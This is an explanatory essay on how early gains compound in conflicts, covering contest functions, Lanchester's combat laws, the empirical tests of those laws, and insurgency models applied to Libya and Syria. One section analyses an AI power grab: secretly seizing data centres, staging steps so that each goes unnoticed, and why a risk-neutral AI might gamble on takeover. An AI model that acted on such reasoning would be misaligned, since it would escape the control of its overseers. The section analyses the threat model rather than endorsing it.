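# Snowball dynamics in conflict: when early gains compound into decisive advantage

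## What does it mean for gains in a conflict to compound?

Gains in a conflict compound when winning brings a side resources that help it win again. This snowball dynamic can appear in wars, elections, struggles between firms and competition over artificial intelligence. It can turn a small early advantage into complete control. Often, though, gains do not compound, and the early winner keeps a modest lead for a while or loses it in the next round.

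Suppose two neighbouring kingdoms each hold 50 units of resources, where a unit is some bundle of soldiers, farmland and money. Because they are equal, each has an even chance of winning when they go to war. The winner of each war takes a fifth of the loser's resources. The first winner gains 10 units, so the second war begins with 60 units against 40. If the first winner wins again, it takes a fifth of 40 and leads by 68 to 32. If it loses, it hands over a fifth of its 60 and trails by 48 to 52.

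A first victory makes a second more likely only if winning brings resources and resources raise the odds of winning. If the victor in the first war gets only a trophy, the second war starts at 50 units against 50, so the first result doesn't affect it. If the victor takes 10 units from the loser but storms and luck decide most battles, having 60 units against 40 makes it only slightly more likely to win than having 50 against 50.

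Power can also concentrate without this loop. In the model in *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025), power raises a player's chance of winning resources, but the winner consumes the prize and adds none of it to its power. Dictatorship can still emerge, because players who fall far behind lose the incentive to invest in catching up. That mechanism depends on how rivals respond to a gap, whereas the loop can run even if nobody changes their behaviour.

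### From resources to odds

Economists describe the step from resources to odds with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' resources or efforts into each side's probability of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, compare it to the production function of ordinary economics, with two differences: the output is a probability, and one side's input works against the other's. The most common version is the ratio form. If one side has x units and the other has y, the first wins with probability

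p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. The higher it is, the more a given advantage in resources raises the odds. (The literature has several names for it. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, wrote of a "mass effect parameter", and Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, of a "discrimination parameter".)

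The exponent m sets how much an advantage in resources matters, and its effect is easier to see in odds than in probabilities. The odds of victory equal the ratio of the two sides' resources raised to the power m. With 60 units against 40, the ratio is 1.5 to 1. At m = 1 the odds are also 1.5 to 1, so the stronger side wins 60% of the time, which equals its share of the resources. At m = 2 the odds are 1.5 squared, or 2.25 to 1, and its chance of winning rises to 69%. At m = 0.5 the odds are the square root of 1.5, about 1.22 to 1, and its chance is only 55%.

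Jia and colleagues note that as m approaches zero, the outcome becomes a lottery in which effort is irrelevant. As m grows without limit, the side with more resources becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer places the standard equations of military combat at this second extreme.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated how decisive real fighting is by fitting the ratio form to battle records. The estimated exponent was 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for 188 observations from World War II. With these exponents, a side with 60 units against 40 has a 57% chance of winning in the earlier period and an 80% chance in the later one. The difference is not a clean measurement of three centuries of military change, because the seventeenth-century data count men, whereas the World War II data are ratios of estimated combat power. A headcount is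 a rough measure of fighting strength, and that roughness by itself tends to lower the estimated exponent. The estimates also apply only to battles, and a side can win most of its battles without winning the war.

Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose to any opponent that commits something. Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, bases the odds on the gap between the two sides' resources rather than their ratio. Even a side that commits nothing then has some chance, which he thought more realistic where there are refuges, poor information and tired victors. Other variants also weaken the link between resources and victory. Jia and colleagues describe functions that allow a draw, and Yu studies head starts, which give a contestant some chance of winning before it makes any effort. If both kingdoms have a head start worth 50 units at m = 1, the stronger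 one's chance of winning falls from 60% to 55%, and its plunder improves its chance in the next war by less.

### Feedback and its two thresholds

A lead in a conflict can create positive feedback, which widens the lead, or negative feedback, which shrinks it. Negative feedback occurs when, for example, frightened neighbours form an alliance or garrisons in conquered land use up the revenue from it. It also occurs through diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to rivals by trade, copying, leaks or theft. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats diffusion as the most serious obstacle to a country that hopes to turn a lead in AI into economic dominance, since the leader has to discover what the followers can copy.

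Most conflicts contain both kinds of feedback, including the one between the two kingdoms. The leader, with 60 units, would gain 8 units by winning the second war but lose 12 if beaten, because it has more to lose. It therefore needs to win at least 60% of the time to keep its lead from shrinking on average. At m = 0.5, it wins 55% of the time and loses an average of about 1 unit per war. At m = 1, the average gains and losses cancel. At m = 2, it gains an average of about 1.8 units.

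The same holds for a lead of any size. When the winner takes a fixed fraction f of the loser's resources, a side's share of the total changes on average by f × (p − s), where s is its present share and p is its chance of winning. For the side that is ahead, p is greater than s when m is above 1 and less than s when m is below 1. The feedback threshold of this conflict is therefore m = 1, the strength of feedback above which leads grow and below which they shrink. The fraction f affects only how quickly they grow or shrink.

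The threshold of 1 is specific to this rule for plunder. If the loser instead always gives up 10 units, whichever side it is, the leader gains on average at any m above zero, because it then needs to win only more than half the time. The threshold depends on both links, so we can learn little from a figure for decisiveness until we also know what the winner gets to take.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, found a similar threshold in a different model, in which rivals divide their effort between producing and fighting, with no authority above them. The arrangement lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, concluded more broadly that "success feeds on success", so one side is likely to achieve hegemony in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low. But the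 breakdown depends on treating each group as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, let group members decide individually how hard to fight, which tempts them to leave the fighting to others. In that model, the balance could survive decisiveness well above Hirshleifer's breaking point, though it became gradually easier to upset.

The position threshold, by contrast, is the share of power above which a side's share tends to rise and below which it tends to fall, for a given strength of feedback. For the two kingdoms at m = 2, it is one half, as symmetry would suggest. Forethought gives an economic example in which a country or trading bloc with more than 50% of world output could outgrow everyone else if growth kept accelerating and technology did not spread.

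The threshold need not be one half, however. Suppose each unit on one side fights as well as two on the other. At m = 2, if that side has 20 units against 80, it fights as though it had 40, and the formula gives it a 20% chance of victory. Its chance equals its share of the units, so on average it neither grows nor shrinks. With 25 units against 75, it would tend to grow, even though a comparison of totals alone would favour the other side.

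Gains only tend to compound. A side above its position threshold can lose the next war and drop below it, and a side with poor prospects can get lucky twice.

### Three meanings of "all-or-nothing"

People often call a conflict all-or-nothing when they fear that it will snowball. The phrase can mean at least three different things, and people make mistakes when they switch between these meanings in an argument.

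It may mean that the outcome is total, as in a duel to the death, where one side ends with everything and the other with nothing. It may mean that the chance of success jumps at some level of power. In a parliament that decides by simple majority, a disciplined party with 49% of the seats can pass nothing alone, but with 51% it can pass whatever it likes. Or it may mean that the result cannot be reversed, as when a retreating army destroys a library that held the only copies of some books.

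Each property can hold without the others. The duel has a total outcome but need not have a jump. If the duellists' chances follow the ratio form at m = 1, a little more training makes survival a little more likely. The parliamentary majority has a jump, but its outcome is neither total nor permanent, because the losing party keeps its seats and may win the next election. Mexico permanently lost roughly half its territory to the United States in 1848, but the loss was far from total. Poland's defeat was total when its neighbours divided the last of its territory among themselves in 1795, yet it regained independence in 1918.

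The fact that a struggle must end with one side holding everything does not mean the stronger side is nearly certain to win. In a contest for the whole world, for example, the stronger side could have only a 60% chance of winning.

The term "decisive strategic advantage", from the debate about AI, combines some of these ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an actor has this advantage if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The word "sufficient" implies a threshold at which such domination is within reach. The domination need not be permanent, and an actor might have the advantage and never use it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough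 today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

It is hard to tell, even with hindsight, whether anyone has ever held such an advantage. In the online reading group on Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one participant suggested that the United States might have dominated the world had it used its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and would hardly have collapsed over a few cities. The reply has some force, since Germany's enormous gains in those years did not last.

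### One large gamble or many small ones

In an AI power grab, AI systems, or people using them, try to take control that others have not granted. The practical question is how much a partial success is worth. An AI system might, for example, secretly gain control of a few data centres. If the owners will eventually notice and cut the power, the data centres are of little use to it unless it can reach a secure position first. In that case the AI is below its position threshold and has to cross it in one leap, so an AI weighing a power grab would be staking everything on a single attempt.

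If it could keep what it took, and use the computing power to take more, it would face many small gambles instead of one large one. That would be easier only if a failed step set it back only a little. Suppose the plan needs ten steps, each with a 90% chance of going unnoticed, and one discovery exposes the whole scheme. The chance of completing all ten is about 35%, so the small gambles add up to a large one. The defenders would also get ten chances to catch it, whereas a single leap might give them no warning.

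Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's argument that many of the considerations that stop humans from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage do not apply to artificial systems. People are reluctant to stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it. A member of KatjaGrace's reading group made the same point about states, arguing that the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk and no moral rule against the attempt might accept.

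That last condition matters a great deal. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources as much as the one before would take any bet with a positive expected gain. An AI that could satisfy most of its goals with a modest, secure share would have good reason to refuse the same bet, especially if it could get that share gradually or by asking for it.

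## Does the stronger side in a battle pull further ahead?

In the example of the two kingdoms, the winner of each war took a fifth of the loser's resources and lost none of its own. Real battles destroy part of both armies, so a victory helps in the next fight only if the winner has enough left afterwards. That depends on how each side's losses vary with the sizes of the two armies.

### Lanchester's two laws

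The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed the standard equations for these losses in 1914. He began with aimed fire, in which every soldier can see and shoot at the enemy. Let x and y be the numbers of units on the two sides, and suppose each unit destroys a enemy units per day. Then

dx/dt = −ay

dy/dt = −ax

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it.

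To find out who wins, MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides the second equation by the first. This eliminates time and gives dy/dx = x/y, or y dy = x dx. Integrating both sides shows that x² − y² stays constant throughout the battle. With 60 units against 40, it is 3,600 − 1,600 = 2,000. When the weaker side has no units left, x² equals 2,000, so the winner has about 45 units. It has lost about 15 units and destroyed 40.

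This result is Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because a larger army fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. The stronger side starts with 60 units against 40, a lead of 1.5 to 1. By the time the weaker side is down to 20 units, the stronger has 49, a lead of almost 2.5 to 1. The gap grows from 20 units at the start to 45 when the weaker side has none left. Aimed fire therefore creates positive feedback within a single battle, before either side captures anything.

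When the two sides differ in quality, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* gives the example of 1,000 rifles against 200 machine guns, each with the firepower of 25 rifles. The two sides are evenly matched. The machine guns have five times the total firepower, but five rifles can fire at each machine gun, so it lasts only a fifth as long as it would against one rifle.

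The larger army has this advantage only while all of it fights at once. MacKay shows that splitting a force into N equal parts, which meet the enemy one after another, divides its fighting strength by N. If the side with 60 units sends them in three groups of 20, its strength falls from 3,600 to 1,200. The side with 40 units then destroys all three groups and has 20 units left.

Lanchester's other law, the linear law, covers fighting in which an army cannot concentrate its fire, such as a series of one-to-one duels or artillery firing blindly into an area. A blind shot is more likely to hit something if the area contains more targets, so each side loses units at a rate proportional to x times y. If the two sides' units are of equal quality, both sides lose them at the same rate and x − y stays constant. The side with 60 units still beats the side with 40, but it has only 20 left. Its relative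 lead grows during the battle even though the gap remains 20 units.

Neither law includes chance, so the side with more fighting strength always wins. (Random versions, in which the weaker side sometimes wins, come later.) *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* also reports several objections by the defence analyst Joshua Epstein. In the equations, armies fight to the death instead of withdrawing to reduce their losses, and a large army always has room to use all its weapons. Both omissions tend to exaggerate how far the stronger side pulls ahead, because an army that retreats in time keeps its remaining units, and on a narrow front many of the larger army's soldiers cannot fire at the enemy.

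### What capture adds

Suppose that each side converts a share c of the enemy units it destroys into units of its own, as an army might repair the tanks its enemy leaves behind. The following calculation is an illustration, with equal fighting quality and invented numbers. Under aimed fire, the equations become

dx/dt = −ay + cax

dy/dt = −ax + cay

Adding the two equations shows that the total number of units shrinks at the rate a(1 − c). Subtracting them shows that the gap between the sides grows at the rate a(1 + c). The battle ends when the gap equals the total, because one side then has all the remaining units. If the battle begins with 60 units against 40, the winner ends with 20 × 5^((1 + c)/2) units. That is about 45 units with no capture, 67 if each side converts half of what it destroys, and 100 if each side converts all of it.

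Capture makes no difference to who wins, however, or to how fast the relative lead grows. Each unit captures ca enemy units a day, so capture enlarges both armies by the same percentage and leaves their ratio alone. The ratio x/y grows at the rate a((x/y)² − 1), in which c does not appear. The battle doesn't end any sooner either. If each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit per day, it takes about eight days whatever the value of c. (Taylor and Parry studied equations for the ratio in *Force-Ratio Considerations for Some Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare* (1975), and showed that they can reveal the winner without a full solution for the size of each army.)

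Capture changes the force that the winner takes into the next battle. Against a fresh opponent with 50 units, a winner with 45 units would lose, while one with 67 would win and, capturing at the same rate of one half, finish with about 72. A winner that converts everything would go from 100 units to 150.

The side with 60 units ends the first battle larger than it began only if c is above about 0.37. This threshold rises to 0.66 in a battle of 51 against 49 and falls to 0.13 in a battle of 80 against 20. A conqueror that wants to grow by capture therefore has good reason to start with its weakest neighbours.

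This growth depends on the square law. Under the linear law, both sides destroy units at the same rate, so they also capture them at the same rate, and the gap stays at 20. For any c below 1, the winner still finishes with 20 units, and capture only makes the fight longer. Capture helps the winner only if it is already destroying more units than it loses. The winner must also be able to use what it captures, which is easier with tanks than with populations.

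### What reinforcement changes

Reinforcements can reverse the feedback. Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, added them to the aimed-fire equations by supposing that each side's economy, population and allies can support an army up to some ceiling. The further an army is below its ceiling, the faster new troops arrive. If both sides have the same ceiling K, resupply rate r and attrition rate a, the equations are

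dx/dt = r(K − x) − ay

dy/dt = r(K − y) − ax

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the sides changes at the rate (a − r). Shooting widens the gap, as before. Resupply narrows it, because the side with fewer troops has more unused capacity and so receives more reinforcements. The feedback threshold is therefore a = r.

Suppose each army has a ceiling of 100 units. Each day, it fills a fifth of its unused capacity, and each of its units destroys a tenth of an enemy unit (r = 0.2, a = 0.1). A battle that starts at 60 against 40 reaches about 70 against 62 after ten days. Both armies then settle at about 67, each losing and replacing almost seven units a day. Even a side that had lost its whole army could recover, because it would initially gain 20 units a day, while an enemy at its ceiling would destroy only 10.

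With the two rates swapped, so that r = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the stronger side leads by about 54 to 21 after five days. After twelve days, the weaker side has almost no units left. The winner has about 68, more than it started with, although it has captured nothing. The loser can still send 10 new units a day, but the winner can destroy more than 13.

When the sides differ, *War Duration* gives three conditions for a stable stalemate. The first is that the product of the two resupply rates must exceed the product of the two attrition rates. The other two are that each side, starting with no army, must be able to send troops faster than an enemy at its ceiling could destroy them. In the stalemate above, if bombing halved one side's ceiling to 50, that side could send at most 10 units a day. An enemy with 100 units would destroy all of them, and the army would shrink towards zero. Bellany concluded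 that modern wars tend towards stalemate on the battlefield, and that the side that does more damage to its enemy's supplies wins. On this account, the Falklands War of 1982 and the Gulf War of 1990–91 were short because one or both sides could not resupply. MacKay (2015) also found that combinations of combat and arms-race equations typically end in a stable stalemate. In those models, a state cannot defeat an insurgency by force alone and has to change the underlying conditions.

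Bellany has too little evidence for this conclusion. Part of it comes from an earlier researcher, Voevodsky, who found that armies in five wars grew quickly at first and then levelled off, as the equations imply. But *War Duration* points out that Voevodsky found this pattern for each side separately, whereas Bellany derives it only for the two sides combined, and only if their rates are equal.

The other part is an estimate for the Western Front in the First World War, with an attrition rate of 0.32 per year and a resupply rate of 0.45. Those rates fall on the stalemate side of the threshold, though a lead would take more than five years to halve, longer than the war lasted. The estimate depends on the size of the French army at the outbreak, which Bellany calls the most problematic figure. He uses 2 million, a rounded average of the 1.3 million men under arms and the 2.5 million including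 reservists. With 1.3 million, the same formula makes attrition slightly faster than resupply, which would mean a runaway.

The ceiling is fixed in these equations, although Bellany acknowledges that a war can bring a side new allies or valuable territory. If winning raised a side's own ceiling or lowered its enemy's, that side could break a stalemate and pull further and further ahead.

### How well do the laws fit real battles?

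To test Lanchester's laws, researchers need daily figures for both armies, which exist for few battles. They choose a law, find the loss rates that make it fit the record best, and usually measure the fit by R². An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the law does no better than guessing the average every day.

They also test a third law, the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses are proportional to its own numbers, not the enemy's. Disease might kill soldiers this way. If both sides lost the same fraction of their units, a force of 60 against 40 would keep its 1.5-to-1 advantage throughout the fighting, so the stronger side would never pull further ahead.

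The square law had its best result in the first test of this kind. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, applied it to the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945, with an extra term for American reinforcements. He had daily troop figures for the Americans, but for the Japanese he knew only that they started with 21,500 men and ended with roughly none. He used the equations to estimate Japanese strength on the days between, and judged by eye that the calculated American numbers matched the real ones. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the exercise by computer and found an R² of 0.994.

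That figure is less impressive than it looks. Stymfal found that many other formulas also scored above 0.99, and the linear and logarithmic laws scored above 0.90. Without daily Japanese figures, researchers could fit each formula using whatever Japanese numbers made it match best. The score also measures the fit to running totals of American troops, which change smoothly and are easier to match than daily losses.

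The laws do much worse on the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and the battle of Kursk in 1943, for which researchers have daily figures for both sides. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, combined men, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one measure of strength and fitted the laws to daily losses. The linear law did best, with an R² of 0.62, but only when he left out units that weren't fighting that day and chose the weights to improve the fit. With all combat units and standard weights, its R² was 0.13.

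| Law | What happens to a lead of 60 to 40, at equal quality | R² at Iwo Jima, American troop numbers (Stymfal) | R² at Kursk, daily losses of fighting units (Dinges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | The ratio and the gap both grow | 0.994 | 0.29 |
| Linear | The ratio grows, the gap stays the same | 0.903 | 0.62 |
| Logarithmic | The ratio stays the same, the gap shrinks | 0.941 | 0.54 |

For the Ardennes, the answer has varied with the method. Bracken searched a grid of possible values over ten days of the campaign and favoured the linear law. Fricker, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), used regression on the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explained that results disagree because many different formulas fit these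 battles about equally well, so small changes in method change which one fits best. None of the three basic laws fits particularly well. For the Korean War, Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that the Inchon–Seoul campaign did not fit a version of the square law with constant loss rates.

Bracken's general formula makes a side's losses proportional to the enemy's numbers raised to a power u, times its own numbers raised to a power v. If the armies are of equal quality, the larger one's relative lead grows when 1 + u − v is positive and shrinks when it is negative. That sum is 2 for the square law, 1 for the linear law and 0 for the logarithmic law. Dinges's best-fitting powers for Kursk put it at about 5.5 for all combat units, −0.4 for units in contact with the enemy, and 0 for units actually fighting. So whether the lead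 in the same battle appears to grow quickly, shrink or hold steady can depend on which soldiers one counts. MacKay cites Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which puts the sum at 0.7. A lead of 60 to 40 would then still grow in relative terms, but the larger side would have only about 8 units left after destroying the smaller one.

Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, found a more direct conflict with the square law. Under the law, an army should lose more, relative to its enemy, on days when it is more heavily outnumbered. But at Kursk, Soviet losses were highest relative to German losses when the Soviets had the most troops relative to the Germans. One explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. But if commanders do this at all, comparing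 days is a poor way to estimate what extra troops would achieve.

The same researchers found that the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many soldiers they had in action, at least after the first few days. This undermines the square law's assumption that more soldiers fire more shots. Lucas and Dinges, in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk* (2004), divided the battle into phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the German withdrawal. According to Pincombe and colleagues, all three laws then reached an R² of about 0.8, but so did a model that used only the average loss for each phase. The sizes of the armies therefore added almost nothing to the predictions once the phase was known.

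The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) sums up the tests on the Ardennes and Kursk with "They failed." The institute, which helped build the Kursk database, is right if the laws are supposed to predict losses from headcounts. But the tests don't refute the reasoning behind the laws, since an army that can bring all its fire to bear on a smaller one should still pull ahead. The equations are useful for working out what follows from such conditions, but they aren't evidence that the conditions usually hold, so the 45 surviving units shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Hwang's estimates of decisiveness are more direct evidence on whether strength raises the odds of winning, because they are based on who won rather than on daily losses, though they leave out the winner's losses.

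## When does captured territory strengthen the captor?

The value of a captured town, unlike that of a captured tank, depends on the loyalties of its people. If they welcome the new army, they can give it recruits, food and information. Otherwise, the army has to leave soldiers behind to police them, and this may use up as many resources as the town provides.

*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) models a civil war in which captured territory strengthens the captor only if the inhabitants already favour the captor or come to favour it. In the model, whether people can change sides determines whether the war can settle into a stable division of the country.

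### Four kinds of territory

Two armies, Blue and Red, hold the whole country between them. A share S of the population supports Blue, and the remaining share, C = 1 − S, supports Red. Either army can hold either kind of region, which gives four kinds of territory:

| | Blue controls it | Red controls it |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue's supporters live there** | SB: Blue attacks from here | SR: Red only polices |
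| **Red's supporters live there** | CB: Blue only polices | CR: Red attacks from here |

Each symbol stands for a share of the population, so SB + SR = S and CB + CR = C. An army liberates a region when it takes it from the enemy with the support of the inhabitants, and subjugates it when the inhabitants oppose it. Two equations describe the war:

d(SB)/dt = f_S × SB × SR − h_S × CR × SB

d(CR)/dt = f_C × CR × CB − h_C × SB × CR

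In the first equation, Blue liberates its supporters at a rate set by f_S, and Red subjugates them at a rate set by h_S. In the second, Red liberates its own supporters (f_C) and Blue subjugates them (h_C). Each term multiplies the attacking force by the size of its target, as in Lanchester's linear law, because a small force hidden among civilians is hard to find.

Atkinson and colleagues assume that each army fights better among friendly people, so f_S > h_C and f_C > h_S. The outcome then depends on what we can call each army's home ratio, which is its effectiveness among its own supporters divided by the enemy's effectiveness among those same people. Blue's home ratio is r_S = f_S/h_S, and Red's is r_C = f_C/h_C. Blue wins the whole country if r_C < S/(1 − S), and Red wins it if r_S < (1 − S)/S. Otherwise the war ends in a stalemate.

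Suppose 40% of people support Blue. Blue then wins only if Red's home ratio is below two-thirds, which means that Blue must be more than 1.5 times as effective as Red even among Red's own supporters. Red wins if Blue's home ratio is below 1.5. The formulas in the paper give these final divisions:

| Blue's home ratio | Red's home ratio | Share of the population Blue ends up controlling |
|---|---|---|
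| 1.4 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 100% |

When both armies are much stronger at home, each ends up holding little more than its own supporters. In the last three rows, Blue's share rises steeply but continuously from 40% to 100% as Red's home ratio falls from 1 to two-thirds.

### Why a head start does not help

These conditions do not include the armies' starting sizes. As long as each side begins with some friendly territory, Blue reaches the same final share whether it starts with 1% of the population or 39%.

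Suppose Blue has taken almost everything and Red holds only one small pocket. A small pocket can launch few attacks but also offers Blue few targets, so its size cancels out when its gains are compared with its losses. Red's supporters, 60% of the population, now live mostly under Blue's police and can be liberated, while Blue attacks with only the strength of its own 40%. The pocket grows if f_C × 0.6 is greater than h_C × 0.4, or equivalently if r_C is above two-thirds. Blue's success has given Red more to win back, and this negative feedback stops the conquest.

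Under the policing assumption, subjugating a region weakens Red without adding to Blue's attacking strength. As a variation on the model, suppose that garrisons could attack as well as police, so that hostile regions added as much attacking strength as friendly ones. With both home ratios at 2, Blue would still end with 20%. With Blue's at 2 and Red's at 1, Blue would take the whole country instead of 40% of it. Home advantage alone can therefore stop a conquest between armies of similar quality. Having to police conquered regions also restrains the better army, which could otherwise use each conquest to make the next.

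Occupying territory ties down troops in garrisons, and it can weaken the captor further if it creates new enemies. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, reviews a model in which a government's misdirected fire kills civilians and the anger brings recruits to the insurgents. If each civilian casualty produces θ recruits, and μ measures the quality of the government's information about its targets from 0 to 1, the government cannot eliminate the insurgency unless μ is greater than θ/(1 + θ). With one recruit per casualty, μ has to be above one half, however large the government's army is. Information also tends to get worse as the insurgents become fewer and harder to find. When the model includes this effect, the government can contain them at a low level but never eliminate them.

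### When loyalty follows control

Up to this point nobody has changed sides. Atkinson and colleagues also consider an opportunistic population, which favours whichever side looks likely to win. They add an equation for S, which simplifies to

dS/dt = α(B − S)

where B = SB + CB is the share of the population that Blue controls and α is the speed at which people switch. If Blue controls 60% of people and only 40% support it, its support rises.

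With this one change, stalemate stops being a stable outcome. Either Blue ends with all the territory and all the support, or Red does, whatever the home ratios. There is still a point of balance, where

S = B = (1 + r_C)/(2 + r_S + r_C)

but it lies on the boundary between the starting positions that lead to Blue's victory and those that lead to Red's.

In the table's row with home ratios of 2 and 1, Blue has 40% of the support and controls 40% of the population, so it sits exactly at this point of balance. If loyalties are fixed, the front eventually drifts back after a lucky offensive. Now suppose loyalties shift, but slowly enough for the front to settle after each change. If Blue's support rises to 41%, its control settles at 46%. Control now exceeds support, so support keeps rising, and when it reaches 50%, Blue takes the whole country. If support slips to 39% instead, control falls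 to 34%. Support then keeps falling, and when it reaches one-third, Blue loses everything.

The stalemate fails whatever the home ratios are, because each extra point of support brings more than one extra point of territory. The exact gain is (1 + r_S)(1 + r_C)/(r_S r_C − 1) points, which is 6 in this example and 1.5 when both home ratios are 5. A strong home advantage therefore greatly slows the runaway but can't prevent it.

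This result depends on everyone being willing to switch sides. If some people follow whoever controls them and the rest never change, the stalemate gives way to an all-or-nothing outcome only when the share of followers exceeds a feedback threshold. In the example with home ratios of 2 and 1, that threshold is a sixth of the population, assuming the others split 40 to 60. With both home ratios at 5 and the others evenly split, it is two-thirds. Above the feedback threshold, early gains also matter, because they can carry a side across the position threshold.

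People may also turn against an army because it has grown. Zuparic, Shelyag and colleagues (2022) drew on this work in *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries*, but assumed that civilians stop supporting a force larger than they can tolerate. In one of their examples, Blue starts with twice Red's numbers. It wins if civilians tolerate a force of that size and loses if they tolerate only half as many. So local support can be a positive or a negative feedback, and a general model cannot predict which it will be in a particular war.

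### Libya, Syria and Afghanistan since 2011

Atkinson and colleagues applied their model to three conflicts then under way. Comparing their readings with later events is a weaker test than it seems, because nobody has measured the home ratios, and anyone who knows how a war ended can find ratios that fit. *When do armed revolts succeed* (2011), the journal version of the paper, acknowledges that no existing data set contains the information needed to estimate these ratios, and describes the model as "descriptive and, at best, diagnostic".

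In the June 2011 draft, Atkinson and colleagues estimated that at least 40% of Libyans supported the rebels. They judged that Muammar Qaddafi's forces had the upper hand even in rebel areas, which puts the rebels' home ratio below 1. The rebels needed 1.5 to survive. Qaddafi was indeed close to winning when NATO intervened. In the model, the rebels can't be defeated if a foreign air force that takes no losses defends friendly regions, but to win they also need help in regions loyal to the enemy. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that a long stalemate was the most likely outcome.

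Tripoli fell in August. The journal version added a third stage, in which NATO's weapons and air support helped the rebels advance. It presented their near-complete victory as the outcome the model implies when Red's home ratio falls far enough. This is partly fair because the draft had already identified the kind of help the rebels would need to win. But neither version estimates the ratio before or after the change, so the fall of Tripoli doesn't confirm the two-thirds threshold.

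The victory did not unite Libya either. allAfrica's *Libya's Political Process Regains Momentum, but Window for Action Is Narrowing* (2026) describes a country still split between a government in Tripoli and rival authorities in the east. In September 2026 the two camps agreed to hold a vote within two years, according to allAfrica's *Libya* (2026). A model with only two sides cannot represent conflict among the winners.

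In their June draft, Atkinson and colleagues counted only Syria's Alawite minority, about 10% of the population, as supporters of Bashar al-Assad. His forces would then have needed a home ratio of at least 9, and the draft predicted that they would lose any armed revolt. By September, Atkinson and colleagues had included Christian and Druze support, which raised the share to 25% and lowered the required ratio to 3, and they had hedged the forecast. Assad fell thirteen years later, in December 2024, but this does little to support a forecast that gave no date. It is also weak support because Iran, Russia and other outside powers fought on different sides in the meantime, and the model allows for foreign help to only one side.

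A later model did no better. Kress reviewed work on wars with three or more sides, in which either one side can beat all the others combined or they all wear each other down. He thought only a dominant player, such as Russia, could end the Syrian war with a victory, but rebels whom Russia had been bombing won in 2024.

The European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, dates the start of the offensive by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham to 27 November. The rebels held Aleppo by 1 December and took Hama on the 5th, Homs on the 7th and Damascus on the 8th. Government soldiers abandoned their positions, and factions from the south joined the offensive and reached the capital first.

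Loyalty to Assad had been failing well before the rebels' offensive, although his fall looks like a population and an army going over to the winner. *Anatomy of a Military Fall* (Sayigh, 2024) describes years of falling living standards that broke an implicit pact with the Alawites, who had lost tens of thousands of men defending him. Assad held Damascus, Aleppo, Hama and Homs throughout that decline, so he should have been gaining support there if loyalty simply followed control. RUSI's *Syria’s rebels had strengths, but it was his regime’s weakness* (2024) does offer some support for the view that people went over to the winner, since it credits the rebels' outreach to communities that had previously backed Assad.

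Fixed loyalties could also produce a sudden collapse if the government's home ratio dropped below its threshold, and there were reasons for it to drop. Sayigh points to the loss of effective help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. Arab Center Washington DC's *Deciphering the Quick Collapse of the Assad Regime* emphasises the rebels' home-made drones, which could hit vehicles and soldiers 30 kilometres away. Loyalties, foreign help and weapons all changed within a few years, so we can't tell from the speed of the collapse which version of the model is more accurate.

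The new government has since gained territory by agreement. In August 2026, Kurdish leaders agreed to merge their forces into the national army and give up the oil-rich region they had ruled for almost 14 years. DW's *What next?* (2026) reports that this left Sweida, a mainly Druze province, as the only area outside central authority. Local militias and Israeli threats have kept government troops out. Sweida resembles the model's case in which a foreign power protects a side within that side's own territory, which prevents the side's defeat but doesn't help it gain anything more.

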